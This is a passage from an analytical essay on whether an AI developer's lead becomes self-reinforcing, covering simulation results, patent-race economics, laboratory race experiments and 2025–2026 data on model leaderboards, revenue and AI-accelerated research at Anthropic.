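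Denial works better than containment against reinvestment because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. In the flywheel archetype with scarce hardware, medium denial slows the gap's growth from 0.15 to about 0.06 a year, and strong denial slows it to less than 0.01. The gap still grows, but too slowly to reach 100-fold within 20 years. Containment does less because two of its three changes affect how fast deployment spreads, which no longer drives the gap when hardware is scarce.

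In the essay, Sytsma concludes that an early, weak intervention is more effective than a late, strong one. But against gaps that grew without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points. The percentages for those gaps come from only about 80 runs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which requires that no feasible policy could restore the balance. The simulations identify divergence from the feedbacks alone. If strong denial is feasible, most of the 100-fold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing technology could have been prevented even after the leader was well ahead.

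### Constant feedbacks

The equations are linear, so each feedback keeps the same strength however large the gap becomes. That assumption is reasonable for small gaps but can give absurd results for large ones. At the flywheel's rate of 0.7 a year with plentiful hardware, a leader that starts out twice as capable as its follower would be billions of times as capable after five years.

If catch-up gets stronger as the gap widens, the gap levels off instead. Suppose the logarithmic gap at first grows by 0.14 a year, but this rate falls by 0.05 for each unit the gap widens. Growth stops when the gap reaches 2.8, which makes the leader about 16 times as capable as the follower.

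Catch-up may also get weaker for countries that lack the means to use what others know. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) compared a model in which every country gains on the leader with one in which countries with too little human capital can fall further behind. Data on productivity growth from 1960 to 1995 supported the second model. In that model, a country's starting position can determine whether it catches up, whereas in Sytsma's model only the strength of the feedbacks does.

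A gap can also settle at a steady size. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2002), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, describe a world with three groups of countries. One group does leading research, another applies technology from abroad, and the poorest does neither well. The gap between the first two widens at first, but technology spreads between them, so in the long run they grow at the same rate and the gap settles. The poorest countries keep falling behind.

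Models of competing AI developers also differ on what happens as feedback continues. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), users' data can tip a market towards concentration once better models attract enough use, but a leader that fails to keep up with progress elsewhere quickly loses economic value. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) identifies conditions in which diminishing returns and catch-up make developers' performance converge, though their models may still differ in what they do best. Returns diminish only partly in Sytsma's model. Each extra unit of deployment adds less to the leader's technology than the one before, but each doubling of the leader's deployment relative to the follower's adds as much as the previous doubling, provided the leader has the hardware.

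### AI as a perfect substitute for workers

The model assumes that AI can replace people in every task. Each unit of AI labour then adds the same amount to output, no matter how much AI a bloc already uses. If the leader has AI equal to 9 workers for each person and the follower has AI equal to 4, the leader has 10 units of effective labour per person and the follower has 5, counting the people themselves. If the leader then increases its AI to 99 workers per person and the follower's AI stays the same, the leader has 20 times the follower's effective labour per person.

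If AI still needs people for some tasks, the gap can be much smaller. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula in Sytsma's Appendix B gives the leader 0.90 units of effective labour and the follower 0.80. When the leader increases its AI from 9 to 99, its effective labour rises only to 0.99. That is 24 per cent more than the follower has, compared with 20 times as much under perfect substitution, because the shortage of human labour limits both blocs.

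Sytsma argues that imperfect substitution weakens the feedback from deployment at first, but the effect disappears once AI does most of the work. That is true only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Below 1, each further increase in AI adds less, so the feedback keeps weakening. If some essential tasks continue to need people, imperfect substitution therefore does more than delay the feedback. It would have less effect on a lead that comes directly from self-reinforcing technology.

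### From income to power

A 100-fold income gap wouldn't necessarily let one bloc control the other. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. It could fail to do so if AGI couldn't do the necessary tasks, or if other ways of doing them were cheaper.

Sytsma's model also leaves out alliances, other countries and trade between the blocs, and it assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend. Trade could either narrow or widen the leader's advantage. If the leader sold AI services to the follower, the follower would benefit from them but might have less reason to build its own industry.

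The blocs also do not choose how hard to compete. They invest according to fixed rules, and in the intervention tests Sytsma sets the follower's response. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later RAND study he wrote with Alvin Moon, lets two states decide repeatedly whether to comply with an agreement on restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of later punishment deters cheating less as AGI appears closer, because less time remains to punish the cheater.

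## Whether competitors who fall behind give up or try harder

In Sytsma's main model, the follower keeps investing by the same rule however far behind it is. Real competitors can decide the race is lost and stop investing, or they can spend more to catch up. If followers stop, the gap grows even when being ahead doesn't help the leader learn.

Economists have mostly studied this choice through patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery wins the prize. In the models, whether a firm that falls behind gives up or tries harder depends on a few assumptions about how research works. In the experiments, people play the part of firms.

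### How a tiny lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms that are identical except that one started research slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The prize would cover the research costs of one firm but not of both, and a firm that stops can't rejoin the race.

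The follower quits at the start, even though discovery is partly luck and its chance is almost as good as the leader's. If neither firm quit, both would lose money on average. As each firm gains experience, it approaches a point where it would rather carry on than quit, even against a rival that never gives up. The leader reaches this point first, and from then on the follower would lose money on average by staying. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. A head start of one day therefore has the same effect as one of a year.

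This result holds only if the follower can never get ahead in experience while the leader keeps working. In a second version of the model, research has two stages, such as finding a concept and then turning it into a patentable design. A follower that is lucky in the first stage can start the second before the leader does, and the former leader may then quit. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leapfrogging, although the follower doesn't skip a stage. The chance of leapfrogging can make it worthwhile for a follower to stay in the race, at least for a time. If the first stage is too expensive or the prize is too small, the follower still quits at the start.

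### A small race with numbers

In the third version, research involves no luck, but each firm learns what the other has done only after a delay. In every round, a firm can quit, advance one step with low effort or advance two steps with high effort. Suppose low effort costs 8, high effort costs 20 and the prize is 100. If both firms finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

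The table shows the firms' expected profits when the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two.

| | Follower quits | Follower chooses high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses low effort | Leader 92, follower 0 | Leader 42, follower 30 |
| Leader chooses high effort | Leader 80, follower 0 | Leader 80, follower −20 |

Neither firm can settle on one choice. If the leader knew the follower would quit, it would choose low effort. But a follower that expected low effort would choose high effort and force a tie. The leader would then choose high effort too, and the follower would be better off quitting.

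Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader chooses high effort 60 per cent of the time, just often enough to reduce the follower's expected profit from fighting to zero. The follower quits 76 per cent of the time. It forces a tie in about 10 per cent of races and so wins about 5 per cent.

If the follower were two steps behind, it would always quit, because even high effort wouldn't let it catch up before the leader finished. If both firms were one step from the finish, each would choose high effort and expect a profit of 30. A firm's expected profit is 30 when the race is level, 80 when it is one step ahead and 92 when it is two steps ahead.

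A larger prize has mixed effects. If it rises from 100 to 150, the follower in the table quits 84 per cent of the time, because the leader has more to lose and chooses high effort more often. Further from the finish, however, the larger prize keeps some followers in the race. A follower one step behind has some chance of continuing with up to four steps left if the prize is 100, and with up to six if it is 150.

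In a model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the follower has a chance only because the leader can't see its effort in time to respond. The sooner the leader can see that effort, the closer behind the follower must be for the race to continue, and if the leader sees it immediately, any lead ends the race. Secrecy about progress therefore encourages followers to keep trying in this model.

### Why the leader may work harder

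In the race with numbers, a firm always knows how far a given effort will take it. Christopher Harris and John Vickers dropped that assumption in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, more effort makes faster progress likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a follower always has some chance and need not quit. They found that the leader still works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987).

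The leader works harder because it is closer to the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a firm can expect to make 20 before completing either of two stages and 50 after completing the first. Completing the first stage is then worth 30 and completing the second is worth 50, so a firm in the second stage has more reason to work hard. The follower can still catch up by luck, but on average the leader pulls further ahead.

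### Why the leader may ease off

These models leave out most of what a laboratory learns along the way. A firm that has worked on a stage for three years is no more likely to complete it tomorrow than a firm that started today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets unfinished work count:

chance of discovery now = effect of current research + effect of accumulated knowledge

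The leader can cut its spending and still have a good chance of making the discovery because of what it already knows. The follower doesn't know enough to do the same.

Doraszelski solved the model by computer for races that last three years on average. In these races, firms forget at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and the loser receives a fifth of what the winner gets. The follower outspent the leader at every size of gap when doubling a firm's knowledge at most doubled the effect of that knowledge on the chance of discovery. The gap in knowledge then shrinks because the follower adds more and the leader has more to forget.

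The answer changes if knowledge has increasing returns. When doubling a firm's knowledge quadrupled its effect, the follower spent less than the leader until the two firms had built up enough knowledge between them, and then it spent more. AI research automation could resemble this case if each advance makes later research more productive. An early lead might then grow before followers started to outspend the leader.

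Even a follower that outspends the leader may cut its spending when the leader advances. In Doraszelski's model, a firm with little knowledge usually does this, while a firm with more knowledge may raise its spending. Doraszelski also finds that if the loser can copy the discovery for free, both firms spend too little, because each would benefit from waiting for the other to pay for the research.

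One of Doraszelski's examples is the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera entered in 1998, well behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project, but it didn't give up and had a draft by 2000. The Project didn't ease off either. It moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster during 1999. Doraszelski counts the race as a win for Celera, although the two announced their drafts together in June 2000.

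### Whether an incumbent has more to gain or to lose

So far, we have assumed that the two firms want the prize equally. But a company that already sells a successful product may want a new one less. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist's new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns, which economists call the replacement effect.

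Suppose an incumbent earns 60 a year from its current product, and a possible entrant earns nothing. With a new product, the incumbent would earn 100. If the entrant introduced the new product instead, the entrant would earn 50 and the incumbent's old product would still earn 20. The incumbent gains only 40 by replacing its own product, while the entrant gains 50, so the entrant has more reason to invest.

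Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that the incumbent also has more to lose. If the entrant is about to introduce the product, the incumbent earns 100 if it keeps its monopoly and 20 if it doesn't. It has 80 at stake and the entrant has only 50, so the incumbent can outspend the entrant. The incumbent's stake is larger because the two firms would earn only 70 between them if they competed, less than the 100 a monopolist earns.

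Both arguments can be right, depending on how likely the entrant is to succeed if the incumbent does nothing:

incumbent's stake = 40 + 40 × probability that the entrant succeeds

In this example, the incumbent has more at stake than the entrant once that probability passes 25 per cent. It might therefore neglect a new technology for years and then spend heavily when a serious rival appears.

The incumbent's extra motive disappears if the new product makes the old one worthless. Whoever introduces the new product then earns 100 and the other firm earns nothing, so the incumbent has no more at stake than the entrant. A dominant company therefore has less reason to outspend its rivals on a radical innovation than on a modest improvement.

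### Close rivals and distant ones

A patent race ends with a single discovery, but most firms keep improving their products. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four colleagues model an industry in which two firms move up one step at a time and are never more than one step apart. A follower has to draw level before it can take the lead.

The effect of competition depends on the firms' relative positions. Suppose a firm that is one step ahead earns 50 and the firm behind earns nothing. Competition determines how much two firms earn when they are level.

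| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm when they are level | 25 | 10 |
| A level firm's gain from moving ahead | 25 | 40 |
| A follower's gain from drawing level | 25 | 10 |

When competition is fierce, firms with equal technology have a strong reason to innovate, because a firm that moves ahead escapes that competition. A firm that has fallen behind has little reason to catch up, because doing so would lead to a price war. Fiercer competition therefore makes one firm pull ahead sooner and the other catch up later, so the industry spends more time with one firm leading and the other discouraged.

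Together, the two effects can produce an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation. As competition increases from a low level, innovation first rises because firms that are level with each other try to get ahead, then falls because more industries have a discouraged follower. Aghion and his colleagues found this pattern in patent data on British firms from 1973 to 1994.

In the basic model, a lead can't exceed one step, because the follower can copy the leader's previous step as soon as the leader takes another. The model can explain why one firm stays ahead, but it can't represent a gap that keeps widening. It also has no distant followers, since even a discouraged one is only a step behind.

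### Patent races in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers set the prize and the costs and observe how much each player invests. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Daniel Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model this way. According to *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), leaders in the experiment did not invest more than followers, and investment did not change with the gap between them in the way the model predicted.

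Kassab and Xie tested a numerical version of the race and found more support for the theory. Their 94 participants each played ten two-player races, for a total of 470. A player needed 16 points to win a prize of 20 units. In each round, players could invest nothing, gain one point for 0.2 units or gain two points for 0.8 units. If both invested, each received an extra point, which represented knowledge leaking between them. Some races started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead.

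In theory, a follower that is at least two points behind should quit at once, and the leader should then take its time. In the experiment, players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of their races, but followers did not simply quit. The table shows average effort on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
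| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Followers invested less than leaders, as the theory predicted, but they still invested a good deal in races they were very likely to lose. They became more cautious with experience. Followers' average effort fell from 1.10 in the first half of the session to 0.95 in the second among people who played the long races first, and from 0.97 to 0.59 among those who played the short races first. Effort fell in both orders, so the length of the races can't be the whole explanation.

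Players also invested more after a round in which knowledge had leaked. Kassab and Xie conclude that leakage encourages effort. But knowledge leaked only if both players had just invested, so the result may partly reflect players who were already investing and kept doing so. Leakage also gave each player one point, so it never narrowed the gap by itself.

Aghion, Stefan Bechtold, Lea Cassar and Holger Herz tested the step-by-step model in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018). They increased competition by lowering what tied players earned. As the theory predicts, tied players then invested more in research. Players who were behind invested less, but only when the race had a short time horizon. With more time, they could still hope to catch up and then take the lead, so catching up was worth more than its immediate reward.

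### Falling behind and taking risks

A follower that doesn't want to quit can also try to go faster by taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In earlier models of the same race, such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), each developer had a fixed strategy, so falling behind could not change its behaviour.

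The researchers recruited participants online and had them play in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

Players also earned a small amount in every round:

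| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

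The main analysis included 338 of the 471 people recruited. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a person's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing how the first participants behaved. The results about race position came from looking for other patterns in the data, so they are exploratory.

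The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals. In the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 45 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

The effect of falling behind was much less clear and depended on what the two players had just done, as the next table shows. The table's figures are calculated from the coefficients of the fullest analysis.

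| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if they had chosen Safe in the previous round and, according to the estimates, less likely if they had chosen Unsafe. Even the 34 per cent figure was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In the simpler analyses, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, but that result wasn't significant either.

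A player's position in this race results from earlier choices. People who like to choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to be ahead, which can hide any tendency for the same person to take more risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations and don't show the effect of one round on the next. The claim in their title that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore stronger than the evidence.

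Followers also had a financial reason to choose Unsafe. It paid 1.4 units more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did, and a player who was sure to lose faced no risk of a setback. For a player who was sure to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, however, one more Unsafe choice raised the risk of losing about 110 units by nearly 7 percentage points, an expected loss of about 7 units. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a player who wanted only to earn more would behave the same way.

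In the experiment, only the winner bore any risk. A real developer that is behind doesn't have this protection. An accident can ruin a company in second place, and it may also harm people who have no part in the race.

The experiment also didn't test whether followers give up. Players couldn't stop, and the faster choice earned them more in every round, whereas a firm normally has to spend more to go faster. The results are more useful as evidence of how competitors imitate each other. If one player's risky choice makes the other more likely to take risks, the behaviour can spread even when neither is far behind.

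### What a laboratory game can and cannot show

Laboratory games are good for separating causes that occur together in real markets. Kassab and Xie had the same people start some races ahead and others behind, so the difference in how often they won can't be due to greater skill or more money. The games can also show that some assumptions about behaviour are too simple. Many followers, for example, kept investing when a perfectly calculating player would have quit.

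The size of the effects doesn't carry over to firms. Kassab and Xie's participants earned an average of about 29 Canadian dollars for two hours, including 10 dollars for turning up, and had the same resources whether they were ahead or behind. A company that falls behind may lose customers, investors and researchers, so it may have to stop even if its managers want to continue. But a large company or a government may pay for a losing project for years.

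Players in these games also knew the prize, the costs and their rival's position after each round. Companies often don't know any of these exactly. A firm that wrongly believes it is close behind may keep spending, and one that overestimates the leader's advantage may quit too soon. Most of the games had only two players, so they can't show what happens when one follower quits and another takes its place.

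A real follower also has options that fall between giving up and trying harder. It can buy a licence from the leader, as Samsung did from Micron, or aim for a part of the market that the leader neglects. In a two-player game with one prize, either option would look like giving up.

### Disk drives and drugs

Evidence from real markets avoids these problems, but firms there don't start ahead or behind at random. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied computer disk drive makers from 1971 to 1988. A drive's storage density is a clear measure of who is ahead. Lerner found that firms behind the leader were the most likely to innovate, which fits Doraszelski's model better than Harris and Vickers's.

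But the followers may not have been trying harder, since copying is usually cheaper than inventing. Lerner's result shows that followers in this industry kept improving their products, but it doesn't directly show how much they spent.

For *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson combined interviews with detailed records, including spending, of individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. If the companies were racing, each should have responded to its rivals' investments by spending more or less. After allowing for influences common to all the companies, they found only a weak relationship between one company's spending and another's. The companies' own skills and new scientific opportunities had more effect on spending.

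The drug industry is an important case because people often use it as the standard example of a patent race. One possible reason drug companies respond weakly to a rival's lead is that coming second still has value. Several companies can patent different drugs for the same disease, and a later drug may have fewer side effects or suit other patients. A company that learns a rival is ahead therefore has less reason either to rush or to quit.

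## How long leads in AI have lasted

AI is a good test of these ideas because developers release new models every few months and outsiders compare the models on the same tasks. Anthropic also made a forecast early enough to check. In a document for investors, which the news site TechCrunch obtained in spring 2023, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023).

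Anthropic's forecast referred to companies in the plural, so it didn't predict a single winner. It is about the models that follow those of 2025 and 2026, so nobody can know before 2027 whether it was right. Anthropic was also trying to raise $300 million at the time, which gave it a reason to tell investors that they had to act soon. But by December 2026 there was enough evidence to see whether the leading companies were extending their lead.

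### Who held the top of Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each date from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

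These figures understate how long developers stay ahead, because a developer that replaces its own best model keeps its lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed in front for 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. Epoch's scores also imply that OpenAI led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

OpenAI's lead lasted, but it didn't steadily widen. The table uses Epoch's scores to compare OpenAI's best released model with the best from any rival on six dates.

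| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best rival model | OpenAI's margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Grok 4 (xAI), 147.1 | 2.9 |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.4 | −2.9 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 155.6 | 0.3 |
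| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 156.3 | 5.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 161.0 | 0.3 |

The largest margin was 5 points, in April, and Anthropic closed nearly all of it in under seven weeks. OpenAI stayed in front partly by releasing four leading models in less than five months, so it usually had a new one ready before a rival could pass the last.

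Some of these margins are too small to mean much. Epoch's range of plausible scores for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170, yet Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader. It also revises old scores as it adds tests. When Claude Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro 161 to 160, giving Anthropic its first lead since June 2024. But Epoch's table of 17 leading models puts GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead.

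In November 2026, the three companies released new flagship models within ten days of each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It also passed Carbon on a second general index, from the company Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

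But the order depended on the task. Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on one test of automated work in Anthropic's own results, and Google claimed that Neon ranked first among coding agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reported that on MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks, OpenAI's leading model was still behind a model Anthropic had offered since July. So two companies can be level on average while one is months ahead at the work customers pay most for.

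### How far behind the other developers are

Every model that led in these comparisons came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Other large American companies have found it harder to keep up. By Epoch's scores, Meta's Muse Spark matched in April 2026 a level that OpenAI had reached four months earlier. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released the same month, was about eight months behind.

Computing power doesn't explain xAI's position. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, although Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, imply that xAI used over seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

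Most of the other high-scoring followers are Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which often publish their models' weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Epoch had earlier put the gap at three months and about 7 points, and describes the change as a slight widening since October 2025. A self-reinforcing lead would also widen the gap, but a change of one month and one point could easily be noise.

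The lead of closed models over open-weight ones appeared to narrow on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The researchers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. They also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, which involved 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

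The best of them was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its lag depends heavily on the measure, as the next table shows. The first row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the last is a calculation from Epoch's scores.

| Measure | Earlier closed model at about the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
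| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 7 months |

These lags are also measured on the day the follower releases a new model, when they are shortest. If Z.ai released nothing for the next three months, its lag on the first measure would grow from 3.4 months to 6.4. A short lag can also coincide with a large capability gap. On the same measure, GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

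AISI warned that its result applied only to hacking and couldn't show whether open-weight models would match two large advances that closed models had made in April. A later test suggests that they hadn't yet matched them. AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave similar figures in an essay in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that he wrote that the leading American laboratories were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has a stake in the race, but his estimate agrees with most of the measurements.

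None of this shows that a new company or a university could build such a model. Anyone who can afford to run GLM-5.2 gets its abilities as soon as Z.ai publishes it, so AI users can be a few months behind the leader even though almost none of them could compete with it.

### The order of revenue

OpenAI also seemed to have a commanding lead in sales. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. Within a year Anthropic had the higher revenue.

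| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $13 billion | $4.6 billion |
| January to June 2026 | About $12.4 billion | $16.2 billion |
| July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | $17 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, so its quarterly figures come from the news site The Information, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*.

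The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through some cloud companies, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI leaves out its partners' share of certain sales. This difference makes Anthropic look larger, but its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have to fall by about a third to match OpenAI's.

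Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales even though OpenAI had the top released model on Epoch's index for nearly all of that half-year. Customers were buying models for specific uses rather than for general ability. OpenAI had led the market for chatbots, and ChatGPT still has 1.2 billion weekly users, but most of the growth in 2026 came from agents that write software, where Anthropic was stronger. OpenAI's lead in chatbots didn't guarantee a lead in the next generation of products, as was also the case with memory chips.

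Anthropic's lead in revenue may not last either. Customers who pay for Claude by usage provided 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they can reduce their spending at any time. Many heavy users have begun to switch to cheaper models, and OpenAI has cut its prices to win business customers. Anthropic itself warned investors that its growth could slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*).

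Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that the amount of text customers process with each company's models is a better measure of leadership than revenue. He says OpenAI's share is growing because it charges less. Khosla has money at stake, but Cabral and Riordan's model partly supports his argument, since a company may accept lower revenue now to gain users and experience.

### Whether AI has made its developers' research faster

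The record so far might be a poor guide to the future if AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. It also says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. Neither figure shows how much sooner the next model arrives, because the tasks that AI takes over may not be the ones that were causing delays.

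Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the confidential version, where its central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible.

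The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and so had made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two.

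METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it continued. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

The evidence has large gaps. METR's staff disagreed, and the finding covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. The journalists Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

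Anthropic said it removed these details partly because they could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, at least some of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that rivals could use, so a leak could quickly reduce its lead.

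Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had just released, hadn't met the threshold, although it was uncertain about this.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated in September that the feedback was too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. AI can make research twice as fast without each improvement leading to a larger one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's test scores rise along a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. The line would stay straight after a single increase in pace but keep bending upwards if acceleration were self-sustaining, and one year of data is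 too little to tell the two apart.

The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that OpenAI's models had shown little improvement on real research tasks. He and METR looked at different companies, and he wrote before METR published its assessment, so both could be right.

METR measured only one developer's speed, but a lead depends on the speed of at least two. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year. At that pace, a rival three months behind trails by 4 points. If both companies double their pace, the rival is still three months behind, but the gap in points doubles to 8. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap grows from 4 points to 12 in six months and keeps growing. Nobody has published an assessment like METR's for OpenAI or Google, so there is no direct way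 to tell which is happening.

### What public figures leave out

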